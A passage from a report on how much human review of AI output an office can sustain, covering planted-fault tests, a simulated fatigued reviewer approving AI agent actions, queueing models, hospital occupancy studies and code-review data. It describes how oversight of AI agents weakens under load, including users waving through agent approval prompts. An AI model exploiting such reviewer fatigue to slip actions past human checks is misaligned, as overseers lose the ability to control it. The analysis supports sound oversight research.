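To find the limit on a reviewer's workload, the office should decide in advance what share of faults its reviewers must catch. Suppose it chooses 70% and plants 100 faults at each workload it tests. If reviewers catch 80% at ten letters a day, the true rate is probably at least 72%, so that workload passes. If they catch 75% at twelve letters, the true rate could be as low as 66%, so the office should stay at ten until it has more data.

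The results can also show whether detection falls gradually or suddenly. On the curve for the report reviewer above, someone with five hours a day catches 86% of faults at 10 reports a day, 78% at 15, 70% at 20 and 57% at 30. If actual detection held steady and then fell much faster than this, time per item alone wouldn't explain the drop. Reviewers might be getting tired or giving up, and the office would have found a threshold like a hospital's.

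Reviewers may do better than usual because they know about the test. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people checked more carefully when they felt accountable for their decisions. A one-week trial would therefore tend to overstate how much reviewers normally detect. If the office runs the test permanently, the extra care becomes part of normal work.

### Why planted faults can be too easy

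The strongest evidence that tests with planted faults overstate detection rates comes from automated reviewers. *RTLReviewBench* compared real, AI-written bugs with bugs planted in the same chip designs. The twelve AI reviewers together missed real bugs in 28 of 504 attempts and planted bugs in only 9 of 504. The paper suggests that planted bugs are easier to catch because they often change one visible symbol, whereas real ones sit inside code that the AI system generated to look right.

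*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a bigger gap in a system that checks AI-written database queries. The system stopped 70% to 100% of planted errors, depending on the type, but only 43.7% of the AI model's own wrong answers.

The closest evidence for people is about repairing faults. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students on a programming course who worked with AI-written code. They fixed planted bugs at their next attempt more often than naturally occurring ones. The students could see that the code had failed its tests, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed the bugs unaided.

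An office can make its test more realistic by using faults that its own reviewers once missed. It can also estimate detection of natural faults by having two people check the same letters independently. If the second person finds 15 faults and the first person found 12 of those, that suggests the first person's detection rate is 80%. This estimate is too high if both people tend to miss the same difficult faults.

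### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks whether sending more of an AI agent's actions to a person for review can make the agent less safe. In Turan's simulation, an automatic guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a chosen score go ahead, and a person has to approve the rest. Turan uses "capacity" to mean the number of reviews a person can do before their reliability starts to fall, whereas this report measures oversight capacity in hours.

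With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it levels off at 20% after 65 reviews. If the guard sends all 125 actions for approval, the reviewer checks almost half of them with a 20% chance of catching a dangerous one.

| Reviews before the person tires | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is sent |
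|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard sends the reviewer too few actions, dangerous ones run unseen, but if it sends too many, the harmless ones tire the reviewer, who then misses more of the dangerous ones. The order of review also matters. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, sending everything could never be worse in this model than sending fewer, because the extra actions would come last and even a tired reviewer would catch a fifth of the dangerous ones among them, while the guard would have let them all run. In practice, agents often need an answer before they can continue, so the requests can't always be sorted first.

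These percentages come from a simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, which is why the best share falls below 100%. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers after a break. The 125 actions deliberately include many hard cases, and one person decided which were dangerous. Turan claims only the general pattern, not the exact percentages, and proposes a study that would fit the curve to real people.

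Existing studies of people support parts of the model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. The paper describes such users as avoiding hundreds of approval requests per session. These are reports of problems, so they don't show how often people stop checking when nothing goes wrong.

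Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents' code had improved, which could have justified approving more of it. They also tracked change over months, whereas Turan's reviewer tires within one run of 125 actions. A planted-error test at several workloads could directly measure fatigue within a run.

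## How full a review queue can run, compared with a hospital

A planted-error test shows how many items reviewers can check in a day and still catch enough faults. If that limit is ten letters, the average load has to stay below ten, because arrivals vary and an average of ten would put the office over its limit on about half of all days. The margin needed depends on how much the load varies and how long items can wait. Hospitals have argued for decades about how large a margin to keep, and they have records of what happened to patients on nearly full wards.

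### Why waits grow before the queue is full

If a letter arrived exactly every half hour and took exactly half an hour to check, a reviewer could work at a utilisation of 1 and no letter would wait. But real letters arrive irregularly, and a reviewer who is idle at ten o'clock can't save that time for three o'clock, when four letters arrive together.

Spare time also lets a reviewer catch up after a delay. Suppose a difficult letter puts a reviewer an hour behind. At 80% utilisation, new letters take up 48 minutes of every hour, which leaves 12 minutes to catch up, so the reviewer needs five hours to recover. At 90% it takes ten hours, and at 95% it takes twenty. The longer recovery takes, the more likely another delay is to occur before it ends.

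The simplest mathematical model of a queue has one reviewer, who takes letters in order of arrival. Letters arrive at random, and most are quick to check while a few take much longer (review times follow an exponential distribution). Let S be the average review time, W the average wait before review starts, and u the utilisation. A new letter waits for the letters ahead of it, and each of those takes S on average. The average number ahead is the arrival rate multiplied by the time a letter spends in the office, which is W + S. Since the arrival rate multiplied by S is u, this gives W = u(W + S), or:

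W = S × u / (1 − u)

The average wait is therefore 4 review times at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The wait rises smoothly, with no threshold below 100%, but at high utilisation it roughly doubles each time the spare capacity halves.

Waits also depend on how much review times vary. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which Bartolucci and Vivo apply to AI-assisted work, adds a factor for this:

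W = S × u / (1 − u) × (1 + c²) / 2

Here c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. It equals 1 in the simplest queue and 0 if every letter takes the same time. Suppose nine letters in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes three and a half hours. The average is still half an hour, but c² is 4. The reviewer spends 70% of their working time on the long letters, so a new letter that has to wait has usually arrived during a long review.

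| Utilisation | Every letter takes 30 minutes | Simplest queue | One letter in ten takes 3.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| 90% | 2.3 hours | 4.5 hours | 11.3 hours |
| 95% | 4.8 hours | 9.5 hours | 23.8 hours |

An office that wants to keep the average wait to two hours can therefore run at 89% of capacity if its letters are all alike, but at only 62% if one in ten is very long. Bursts of arrivals, for example after a product release, lengthen waits just as variable review times do. An approximation by the mathematician John Kingman accounts for bursts by replacing the 1 in the formula with a measure of how unevenly items arrive. If that measure is 3 instead of 1, waits in the simplest queue double.

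Sharing a queue shortens waits a lot. If four reviewers each have their own pile of letters at 95% utilisation, the average wait is 19 review times. If they share one pile, it falls to about 4.5, because no reviewer sits idle while a letter waits for someone else. This works only if any of the four can review any letter, and sharing doesn't help once the load exceeds capacity.

All these figures are long-run averages, and a busy queue takes time to reach them. If a reviewer's utilisation jumps from 80% to 95%, waits may take weeks or months to settle at the new level. A manager who sees short waits soon after the load grows might wrongly conclude that the office can cope.

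### How long a surge lasts

Suppose an office can review 100 items a day and receives 110 a day for 30 days. The backlog grows by ten items a day, which hardly anyone would notice in the first week. After 30 days it has reached 300 items, and a new item waits three days. If arrivals then drop to 95 a day, the office can reduce the backlog by only five items a day, so clearing it takes another 60 days.

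Recovery time depends heavily on the arrival rate after the surge. The office would clear the backlog in 15 days at 80 arrivals a day, but would need 300 days at 99. An office that normally runs close to capacity may therefore cope well in ordinary weeks but take most of a year to recover from one bad month.

Reviewers in this example are fully busy on all 90 days, whether the queue is growing or shrinking, so the office can't tell which is happening by measuring how busy they are. It has to compare the work that arrives with the work it can do. During the surge, at 110% utilisation, the queue grows at a steady rate. A sudden deterioration would have to come from something the arithmetic leaves out, such as a change in how people work under pressure.

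### A threshold in German hospitals

The best-known evidence for such a change comes from *Stress on the Ward* (2013), in which Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes studied 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. All the patients had one of six dangerous conditions, such as a heart attack, a stroke or pneumonia. For each day of a patient's first week, the researchers tested whether the highest occupancy the patient's department had reached since admission predicted death.

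The researchers fitted a line that could bend at one point and estimated that point from the data. The estimate was 92.5% occupancy (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 96.0%). Below that level, occupancy had no clear link with mortality, but above it the risk of death rose steeply. When the researchers allowed up to nine bends, the best-fitting line still had only one.

About 17% of the patients (14,321 people) experienced occupancy above the 92.5% threshold, and 541 of them died. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that 78 of those deaths would not have happened if occupancy had stayed at or below the threshold. That is about one in seven of the deaths in this group and one in 55 of the deaths in the whole sample.

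Kuntz and colleagues explain the threshold as the point where hospitals run out of buffers. The first buffer is empty beds. Managers can then ask for overtime, borrow staff from other departments, hire temporary nurses and cancel planned operations. Doctors and nurses also work harder and prioritize the sickest patients. While these measures last, patients are about as safe as before. Once they run out, staff start to cut corners even with seriously ill patients, and stress makes errors more likely. The study didn't observe these steps, so they are only a plausible explanation of the threshold.

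Kuntz and colleagues found nearly the same threshold after correcting for early discharge in two ways. Early discharge could be a rival explanation because doctors in a full department may send healthier patients home early. The remaining patients would then be sicker on average, and more of them would die even if occupancy itself had no effect.

The definition of capacity is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to reuse the number. The researchers had no reliable count of usable beds, so they used the largest number of patients each department had at midnight during the period. The threshold is thus 92.5% of a department's highest midnight count. They also had no daily staffing figures. An office that reviews AI output can't adopt 92.5% as its limit, because the peak number of patients in a German hospital department doesn't show how many hours reviewers need for a proper check.

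The shape of the curve matters more than the exact number because it affects which remedies work. If the risk of death rose in a straight line with occupancy, moving a patient from a full hospital to a quieter one would raise the risk in the second as much as it lowered it in the first. With a threshold, the move helps as long as the second hospital stays below it. Kuntz and colleagues calculated that if nearby hospitals like those in their sample pooled their beds, average occupancy would stay the same, but the number of patients who experienced occupancy above the threshold would fall from 14,321 to 10,114. That would have prevented 27 of the 78 deaths, or about 34%. The calculation leaves out the cost and risk of moving patients.

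Extra staff also help mainly on the busiest days. Adding 1% to capacity with permanent staff would cost the hospitals €30.4 million a year and save about 22 lives. Only 4% of department-days were above the threshold. If the hospitals built the extra beds but called in doctors and nurses only on those days, they would save the same number of lives for €17.4 million a year. A review office could similarly train colleagues from other teams to help on its busiest days. In both cases, the saving depends on qualified people being free at short notice.

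### Other hospitals, other results

*The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality* (Sharma, Moffa and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1.15 million stays in 102 Swiss hospitals. Each extra day a patient spent in a very full hospital raised the odds of dying within 14 days by 2%. The occupancy that counted as very full ranged from 42.1% in one small hospital to 95.9% in a university hospital.

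These levels aren't thresholds in the German sense, though. The researchers counted a day as very full if it was among the busiest 15% or so of that hospital's year, and compared this cut-off with a few others. A hospital whose occupancy swings widely automatically gets a low cut-off. The study therefore supports a link between busy days and deaths, but it can't show that each hospital has a point at which the risk jumps. *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*, a University of Basel summary by Niggli, goes further than the data when it describes a separate threshold for each hospital. It does give a sensible reason why small hospitals could get into trouble at lower occupancy. They are about 60% full on average, but their patient numbers vary much more than their staff numbers.

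Sharma and colleagues also criticise the German study for ignoring how today's occupancy affects tomorrow's admissions and discharges, which in turn affect occupancy. When they corrected for this in their own data, the estimated effect rose from 1% a day to 2%.

Other studies find no effect or only a partial one. *Intensive care unit caseload and workload and their association with outcomes* (Zajic, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2024) examined 415,584 admissions to 144 Austrian intensive care units. When a unit had more patients than planned beds, the risk of death was only 6% higher than at 76% to 100% occupancy, and the difference could have been due to chance. Austrian rules require at least two nurses per bed, and three in the most advanced units, which the researchers think kept patients safe. During the pandemic, from 2020 to 2022, the same overcrowding was associated with an 18% higher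 risk. The units seem to have had enough spare capacity in normal years but not during the pandemic, though the study had no data on how many staff worked each shift.

*The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality* (Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani, 2022) compared English hospitals from 2010 to 2018. Where occupancy was five percentage points higher, overall mortality was 1.1% higher and mortality after surgery was 3.1% higher. But the study found no link with deaths from heart attacks, hip fractures or strokes, all of which the German study also covered. It used yearly average occupancy, which could hide the effect of a few dangerously full days. Most of the links it did find came from long-standing differences between hospitals, so something else about the busier hospitals might explain them.

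Some evidence suggests that risk rises gradually with occupancy instead of jumping at a threshold. *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk* compared intensive care patients with COVID-19 by how full the unit was when they arrived. Relative to units 45% to 85% full, the odds of death were 17% lower in units less than 45% full and 23% higher in units more than 85% full. If risk rose only above a threshold near 90%, patients in the emptiest units shouldn't have done better than those in the middle group.

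Emergency department crowding also affects some places more than others. In *Emergency department crowding and mortality in 14 Swedish emergency departments*, admitted patients in Stockholm had a risk of death that was 6% higher after moderate crowding and 11% higher after severe crowding, but patients in Östergötland county had no increase.

*A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality* found that in English hospitals, bed occupancy predicted deaths only about a third as strongly as the number of doctors per bed. This fits the Austrian result and suggests that patients suffer more from a shortage of staff attention than from a shortage of beds, so beds may be the wrong thing to count. In AI oversight, the similar mistake would be to count reviewers or review slots instead of qualified hours.

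The hospital studies make a threshold plausible in some places but don't establish a general rule. If AI oversight has a threshold, it probably depends on each office's buffers.

### The 85% rule

Many hospitals aim for an average occupancy of about 85%. The German threshold of 92.5% applies to a single day, so a department that averages 85% may still exceed it quite often.

The 85% rule comes from a 1999 computer simulation by Bagust and colleagues. *Myths of ideal hospital occupancy* (Bain, Taylor and colleagues, 2010) quotes the original wording, "Risks are discernible when average bed occupancy rates exceed about 85%", and argues that this applied only to the simulated hospital. Other writers had presented it as a law of queueing theory that also covered banks and ticket booths. According to the paper, the right level depends on how patients arrive, how long they stay, how many beds there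 are, and how bad it is to turn a patient away compared with keeping a bed empty.

Three emergency doctors, Mountain, Fatovich and McCarthy (2010), defended the rule in a reply with the same title, *Myths of ideal hospital occupancy*. They accepted much of the mathematics but wrote that, in practice, hospitals with a reported occupancy of around 85% or more routinely run out of beds for new patients. Occupancy in big hospitals can vary by 15 to 20 percentage points, and they didn't want hospitals to wait for perfect models while patients were dying. A rough rule may be better than none, but later work suggests that 85% is too high for most wards, so a hospital that relies on it may have too few beds.

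The main reason is size. The Strategy Unit (2024), an analysis team in the English health service, gives a simple model of the children's beds at a hospital in Greater Manchester. With 34 beds, average occupancy is 54% and every bed is full 0.1% of the time, while with 22 beds those figures rise to 85% and 34%.

Pratt and Wood (2021), in *Addressing overestimation and insensitivity in the 85% target for average bed occupancy*, simulated wards of different sizes using English data on how long patients stay. The right average occupancy was between 45% and 79% for a ward with 15 beds, depending on the type of patient, and between 64% and 84% for one with 50. The target also depends on how often the hospital is willing to run out of beds. For adult mental health wards with 25 beds, accepting a shortage on 5% of days instead of 2% raised the target from 67–74% to 75–82%. Yet a Swedish government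 agency still recommends 85% for emergency care and 95% for planned care, according to *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*. The higher figure allows for planned care being more predictable.

An office that reviews AI output can calculate its own target in the same way. Suppose tests show that a reviewer can handle ten letters a day, and the daily number arriving for each reviewer has a standard deviation of two. If every letter needs an answer the same day, and the office is willing to exceed the limit on 2% of days, it should plan for an average of about six letters per reviewer. If letters can wait until the end of the week, quiet days make up for busy ones and the average can rise to about eight. Letting four reviewers share their letters has almost the same effect. These figures assume that arrivals vary independently from day to day and from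 reviewer to reviewer. If everyone is busy at the same time, as after a product release, sharing helps much less.

A review office has an advantage over a hospital because it can let work wait, which a hospital can't do with a stroke patient. The office loses this advantage when an AI agent can't continue without approval, or when a developer releases a model on a fixed date.

### How AI drafts can lengthen a queue

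Bartolucci and Vivo use the formula for variable review times to show that AI can save time on the average task and still make tasks wait longer. They compare a team that does everything by hand with one that reviews AI drafts. Manual tasks take an hour on average and vary little, with a c² of 0.10. With AI, someone spends half an hour reviewing each draft, but in 15% of cases an error gets past the reviewer, and the team later spends an average of 2 hours 20 minutes fixing it. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but c² rises to 1.25.

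The table gives the average waits that follow from their formula for a team that can do one hour of work per hour.

| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, manual | Average wait, AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 hours | 0.33 hours |
| 0.6 | 0.83 hours | 1.00 hours |
| 0.76 | 1.74 hours | 1.74 hours |
| 0.9 | 4.95 hours | 3.11 hours |

At 0.6 tasks an hour, AI cuts the work per task by 15% but lengthens the wait by about ten minutes, because new tasks sometimes get stuck behind a long repair. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the manual team is so close to full capacity that the time AI saves outweighs the extra variation. In general, AI shortens the wait only if:

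(1 + c²ₐ) / (1 + c²ₘ) < (Tₘ / Tₐ)² × (1 − uₐ) / (1 − uₘ)

T is the average human time per task, and the subscripts a and m stand for AI and manual work. The left side is 2.05 here. The right side is 1.70 at 0.6 tasks an hour and reaches 2.05 at about 0.76 tasks an hour.

The effect is smaller if we count the total time from a task's arrival to its completion. At 0.6 tasks an hour, the total is 1.83 hours by hand and 1.85 hours with AI, because the shorter work almost makes up for the longer wait. With these numbers, AI never adds more than about a minute to the total. It would add more if repairs were rarer and longer.

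Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and didn't measure them in a workplace. Their formula also treats a repair as part of the original task, whereas real repairs usually come back days or weeks later. A team that wants to check its own case has to record all the human time each task takes, including later corrections and complaints, for long enough to include the rare tasks that take up a lot of time. If customers or another department make the repairs, the team's own records will make AI look better than it is. A separate condition, which involves only the average human time per task, determines whether AI can bring a queue that is already over capacity back within it.

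### When a congested office stops checking

So far, reviewers have spent the same time on every draft. Bartolucci and Vivo also consider a reviewer who glances at a draft, estimates the probability π that it contains an error, and then decides how long to check it. Checking for r hours reduces that probability to πe^(−kr), where k is how quickly the reviewer finds errors. An escaped error costs K. Each hour of checking costs θ, because it delays everything else in the queue. The reviewer chooses r to make θr + Kπe^(−kr) as small as possible, and the best choice is to check nothing unless:

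π > θ / (kK)

When the queue gets longer, an hour of checking delays more items, so θ rises and the reviewer passes riskier drafts unread. Even a reviewer who is neither lazy nor tired would do this, because it minimises the total harm from delays and missed errors, given how many items are waiting.

In the paper's example, tasks keep arriving at the same rate, but the share of risky drafts goes up. Drafts then need more work, the average wait rises from 0.75 to 1.76 hours, and θ triples. The reviewer at first checks every draft with an error risk above 10.6%, but later only those above 32.9%. Review time for a draft with a 30% risk falls from about half an hour to nothing, and for one with a 50% risk from 46 minutes to 13.

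Reviewers stop checking a draft as soon as more checking isn't worth the delay, so the limit is also the probability that a checked draft still contains an error. Congestion therefore triples the errors left in checked drafts as well. The team is still busy only 62% of the time, up from 50%, so a manager who looked at working hours would see plenty of spare capacity.

The size of the effect depends on K. If escaped errors cost ten times as much, the limit is ten times lower for the same θ. An office could prevent this trade-off by setting a minimum review time for each type of item and accepting longer waits. The model also assumes that reviewers can judge an item's risk accurately at a glance, which is doubtful for AI drafts that look right but contain errors.

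The model can have more than one stable outcome for the same team and workload. Bartolucci and Vivo report the least congested one, but there may be another with longer waits and less checking. In principle, an office could fail suddenly if a temporary surge pushed it from the better outcome into the worse one, and it might stay there after the surge ended. Bartolucci and Vivo leave open how an office would move between the two, so this is only a possibility.

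### Hidden failure

A review office differs most clearly from a hospital in how it can handle excess demand. A full hospital can't split a bed between two patients, but a review office can accept twice as many reports without a queue by spending half as long on each. Reviewers of AI-assisted code seem to have started doing something like this.

The table is for a hypothetical office that can review 200 reports a week at half an hour each, where one report in ten contains a fault. It uses the detection curve from the report reviewer's example.

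| Reports per week | Backlog after ten weeks at half an hour each | Minutes per report if there is no backlog | Escaped faults per week without a backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 30 | 2.9 |
| 250 | 500 | 24 | 4.5 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 15 | 12.0 |
| 600 | 4,000 | 10 | 25.9 |

If the office keeps spending half an hour on each report, customers complain and the manager has a reason to ask for more staff. If it cuts the time instead, every report goes out promptly, but doubling the number of reports quadruples the number of escaped faults. This curve still has no threshold, as was the case with the patent examiners.

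The decline would be much sharper if reviewers needed several minutes to understand a report. With eight minutes of preparation, a reviewer who has half an hour still catches 80% of faults, but one who has 15 minutes catches only 45%, and one who has ten minutes catches 16%. Review could then resemble a hospital that copes until it is nearly full, particularly for long and complicated items such as audits or large code changes.

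Nurses can also divide their attention among more patients, and Kuntz and colleagues describe reduced quality of care as a hidden buffer that staff use when the other buffers run out. The crowding was visible, but no head of department could have noticed the estimated 78 deaths it caused, because they were spread over 256 departments, or about one for every three. Kuntz and colleagues calculate that if high occupancy raised mortality from 5% to 5.5%, and 15% of patients experienced it, a study would need more than 85,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

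A review office is less able than a hospital to learn from its failures, because a hospital knows which patients died, while many errors that get past reviewers are never discovered. But a review office can plant errors and learn from the ones its reviewers miss without causing harm, which a hospital can't do.

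## How overload shows in code review

Software teams record who reviewed each change, when, and what they wrote about it, so code review is the best place to see what happens to reviewers when AI output grows. A developer proposes a change to a shared program by opening a pull request. In a *code review*, one or more colleagues read the changed lines, comment on them, and approve the change or ask for corrections. Someone then merges the change into the program, and the team can revert (undo) it if it causes trouble. Reviewers look for faults, but reading each other's code is also how a team keeps track of how its program works.

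### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month and put no limit on spending for AI coding tools. The study used 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, a panel of 802 developers, and logs of who used the tools each month.

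The developers who adopted AI early were already more productive, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated its effect. A study by He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. This staggered difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that affected everyone equally, such as a holiday month. It still gives a wrong answer if developers changed how they worked for some other reason in the same month they started using AI.

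By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. By one estimate, developers' own use of AI accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, and it is unclear how much of it AI caused. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't raise the count by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

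### What happened to the reviewers

| | Before the target | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with only silent approval | about 50% | about 50% |

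A *silent approval* is one with no written comment. People reviewed more pull requests after the target, although the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were later about 310. People reviewed 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The number of pull requests with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, a factor of about 1.7, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had time for a fixed number of thorough reviews and to have simply approved the rest. But a silent approval can also follow a careful reading that found no problems, and the researchers had no record of how long anyone spent reading.

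The load per reviewer doubled, even without counting the larger size of each pull request. If reviewers had been using more than half of their capacity before and had no more hours afterwards, the company passed saturation. It still merged nearly everything, and it avoided a growing backlog by lowering human coverage and, probably, by thinning.

Overall waiting times could easily have misled managers, because they improved as more pull requests skipped thorough review. In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests came to take more than about 66 hours from first saved change to merging, and this figure fell again in early 2026. For pull requests with a written human comment, the same figure peaked near 114 hours and then stayed around 73, still above the 63 hours recorded before the rise.

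Comments and coverage declined over many months while the company kept shipping code. This looks different from the sudden deterioration in the German hospitals, but these records don't show what share of faults reviewers caught, so a sharp drop in detection could have gone unnoticed.

He and colleagues only describe the trend in review, without the careful design behind their output estimate, because automated review reached all developers at about the same time and left no comparison group. Overload may have pushed people out of reviewing, or managers may have decided that AI reviewers were good enough. Late in the period the company did begin to approve some pull requests automatically. The evidence also comes from a single company with unusually generous AI budgets, and few others will have seen volume triple so quickly.

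At Meta, the number of significant lines in each change more than doubled in a year, and each developer submitted 51% more changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling and that some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub get no review. AI agents do most of the reviews that take place, and the people involved are often giving an agent instructions rather than judging its work.

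### Was the missing review needed?

The company's code didn't visibly get worse. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the week after merging an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. Authors seem to have been busier in general rather than busy fixing the AI's mistakes.

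One possible conclusion is that much human review was unnecessary. If reviewers' comments had been stopping many serious faults, reverts should have risen when the share of changes with a human comment halved, unless AI reviewers were catching the same faults. Some companies already act on this view. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." It also notes that the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a version of Linux, require human review of every pull request.

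He and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, that the evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality. But reverts and quick fixes don't capture production incidents, code that is hard to maintain, or faults that take months to surface. A falling share of reverts can also hide a rising total. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, which could be a sign of better or worse code, because without the company's list of reported bugs the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones.

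Meta has the most encouraging data on incidents. Its automated system reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. Teams reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the changes it reviewed caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Experts who examined the incidents didn't think a human reviewer would have caught any of them.

But the system only merges changes it has already rated as safe. For code written by people, it considers by default only the 5% with the lowest predicted risk. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause 40% of the incidents, so each would be about a thirteenth as likely to cause one as a flagged change. Much of the gap in incident rates could therefore come from selection. The results support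 skipping human review for changes that pass a strict screen, which is a much smaller step than skipping it wherever reviewers run out of time.

*Vibe Coding* (2026) reports worse figures from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams. In Faros's data on 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains from AI. Faros has a commercial interest in such findings, and increases across whole teams don't show that missing review caused them. Still, the figures are a reason not to generalise from Meta.

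A team that watches only reverts can conclude that AI-written code is better than human-written code and miss damage that builds up slowly. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, followed 3.52 million code changes at Google over a year. In C++, a programming language common where speed matters, developers reverted AI-written changes about 10% less often than human-written ones. But the computing time used by functions written mainly by AI grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for functions written mainly by people. Memory use grew to 1.36 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times.

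The Google study doesn't settle whether human review is needed, because people still reviewed the changes. On AI-written changes, reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that had to be resolved before merging, although those changes were also much larger, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33. Their reviews may partly explain the low revert rate, but they didn't prevent the higher running costs, so gradual damage can get past human reviewers too.

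The best-controlled evidence on maintainability is reassuring. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with 151 professional developers, in which AI cut the median time for a task by 30.7%. Different developers then extended the code without AI. Those who worked on AI-assisted code were about as fast, and produced code of about the same quality, as those who worked on code written without AI. The experiment covered only one round of changes, though, and maintenance problems can build up over years. In open-source projects, *From Conversation to Contribution* found no broad decline in code quality after AI adoption, but reported problems took much longer to resolve.

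*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, 2026) traced problems introduced by about 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 GitHub repositories and found that 22.7% of those problems remained in the latest version. We would need the same figure for human-written code to know whether that is high.

The evidence makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it doesn't show that the lost review was worthless, because none of these studies compares similar changes with and without human review. A company could make that comparison by randomly choosing some of its low-risk changes to skip human review, then tracking incidents, repairs and running costs in both groups for a year or more.

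Even a good result in that trial would not address one argument for human review. Bodkin and colleagues hold that approval without comprehension is meaningless, because somebody has to understand what the organisation is building. One developer told Newman and colleagues that reviewing was their main way of knowing what was happening in the product, so the developer hesitated to let their own AI review agent run unattended.

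### What reviewers find hard and what helps

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot of code. They then surveyed a random sample of the company's developers who had recently commented on code, and used 2,590 responses from July and August 2026. About 9% of the people they emailed responded, and struggling developers may have been more likely to answer. Each question went to only some of the respondents.

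The most common difficulty was the size of pull requests, which 47% of respondents said were too large at least half the time. Respondents also felt pressure to review faster (41%) and were less thorough than they wanted to be (35%) at least half the time. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47% said this lack of thoroughness had become more common, and 19% said it had become less common. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%.

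Some of the trouble in code review comes from authors who don't understand their own code. Asked how often an author couldn't explain a change, 49% of respondents said more often than before and 26% said less often. One interviewee used to read a colleague's code less closely if the colleague had a good record, but now checks every pull request as closely as an intern's, because they can't tell how much of the work the colleague did. Tailored cover letters stopped being a quick cue for employers for much the same reason. Another interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

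Respondents said that pull request descriptions lacked needed context less often than before and that they saw fewer repeated mistakes. But the interviewees, who had heavier review loads, complained of more repeated mistakes. Overload may therefore fall on a few busy people and barely show in a company-wide average.

The survey also asked which remedies had helped most. Respondents could pick two from those they had used or seen.

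| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what they intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the program | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| The team blocks pull requests that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
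| The organisation assigns more people or hours | 31% | 11% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

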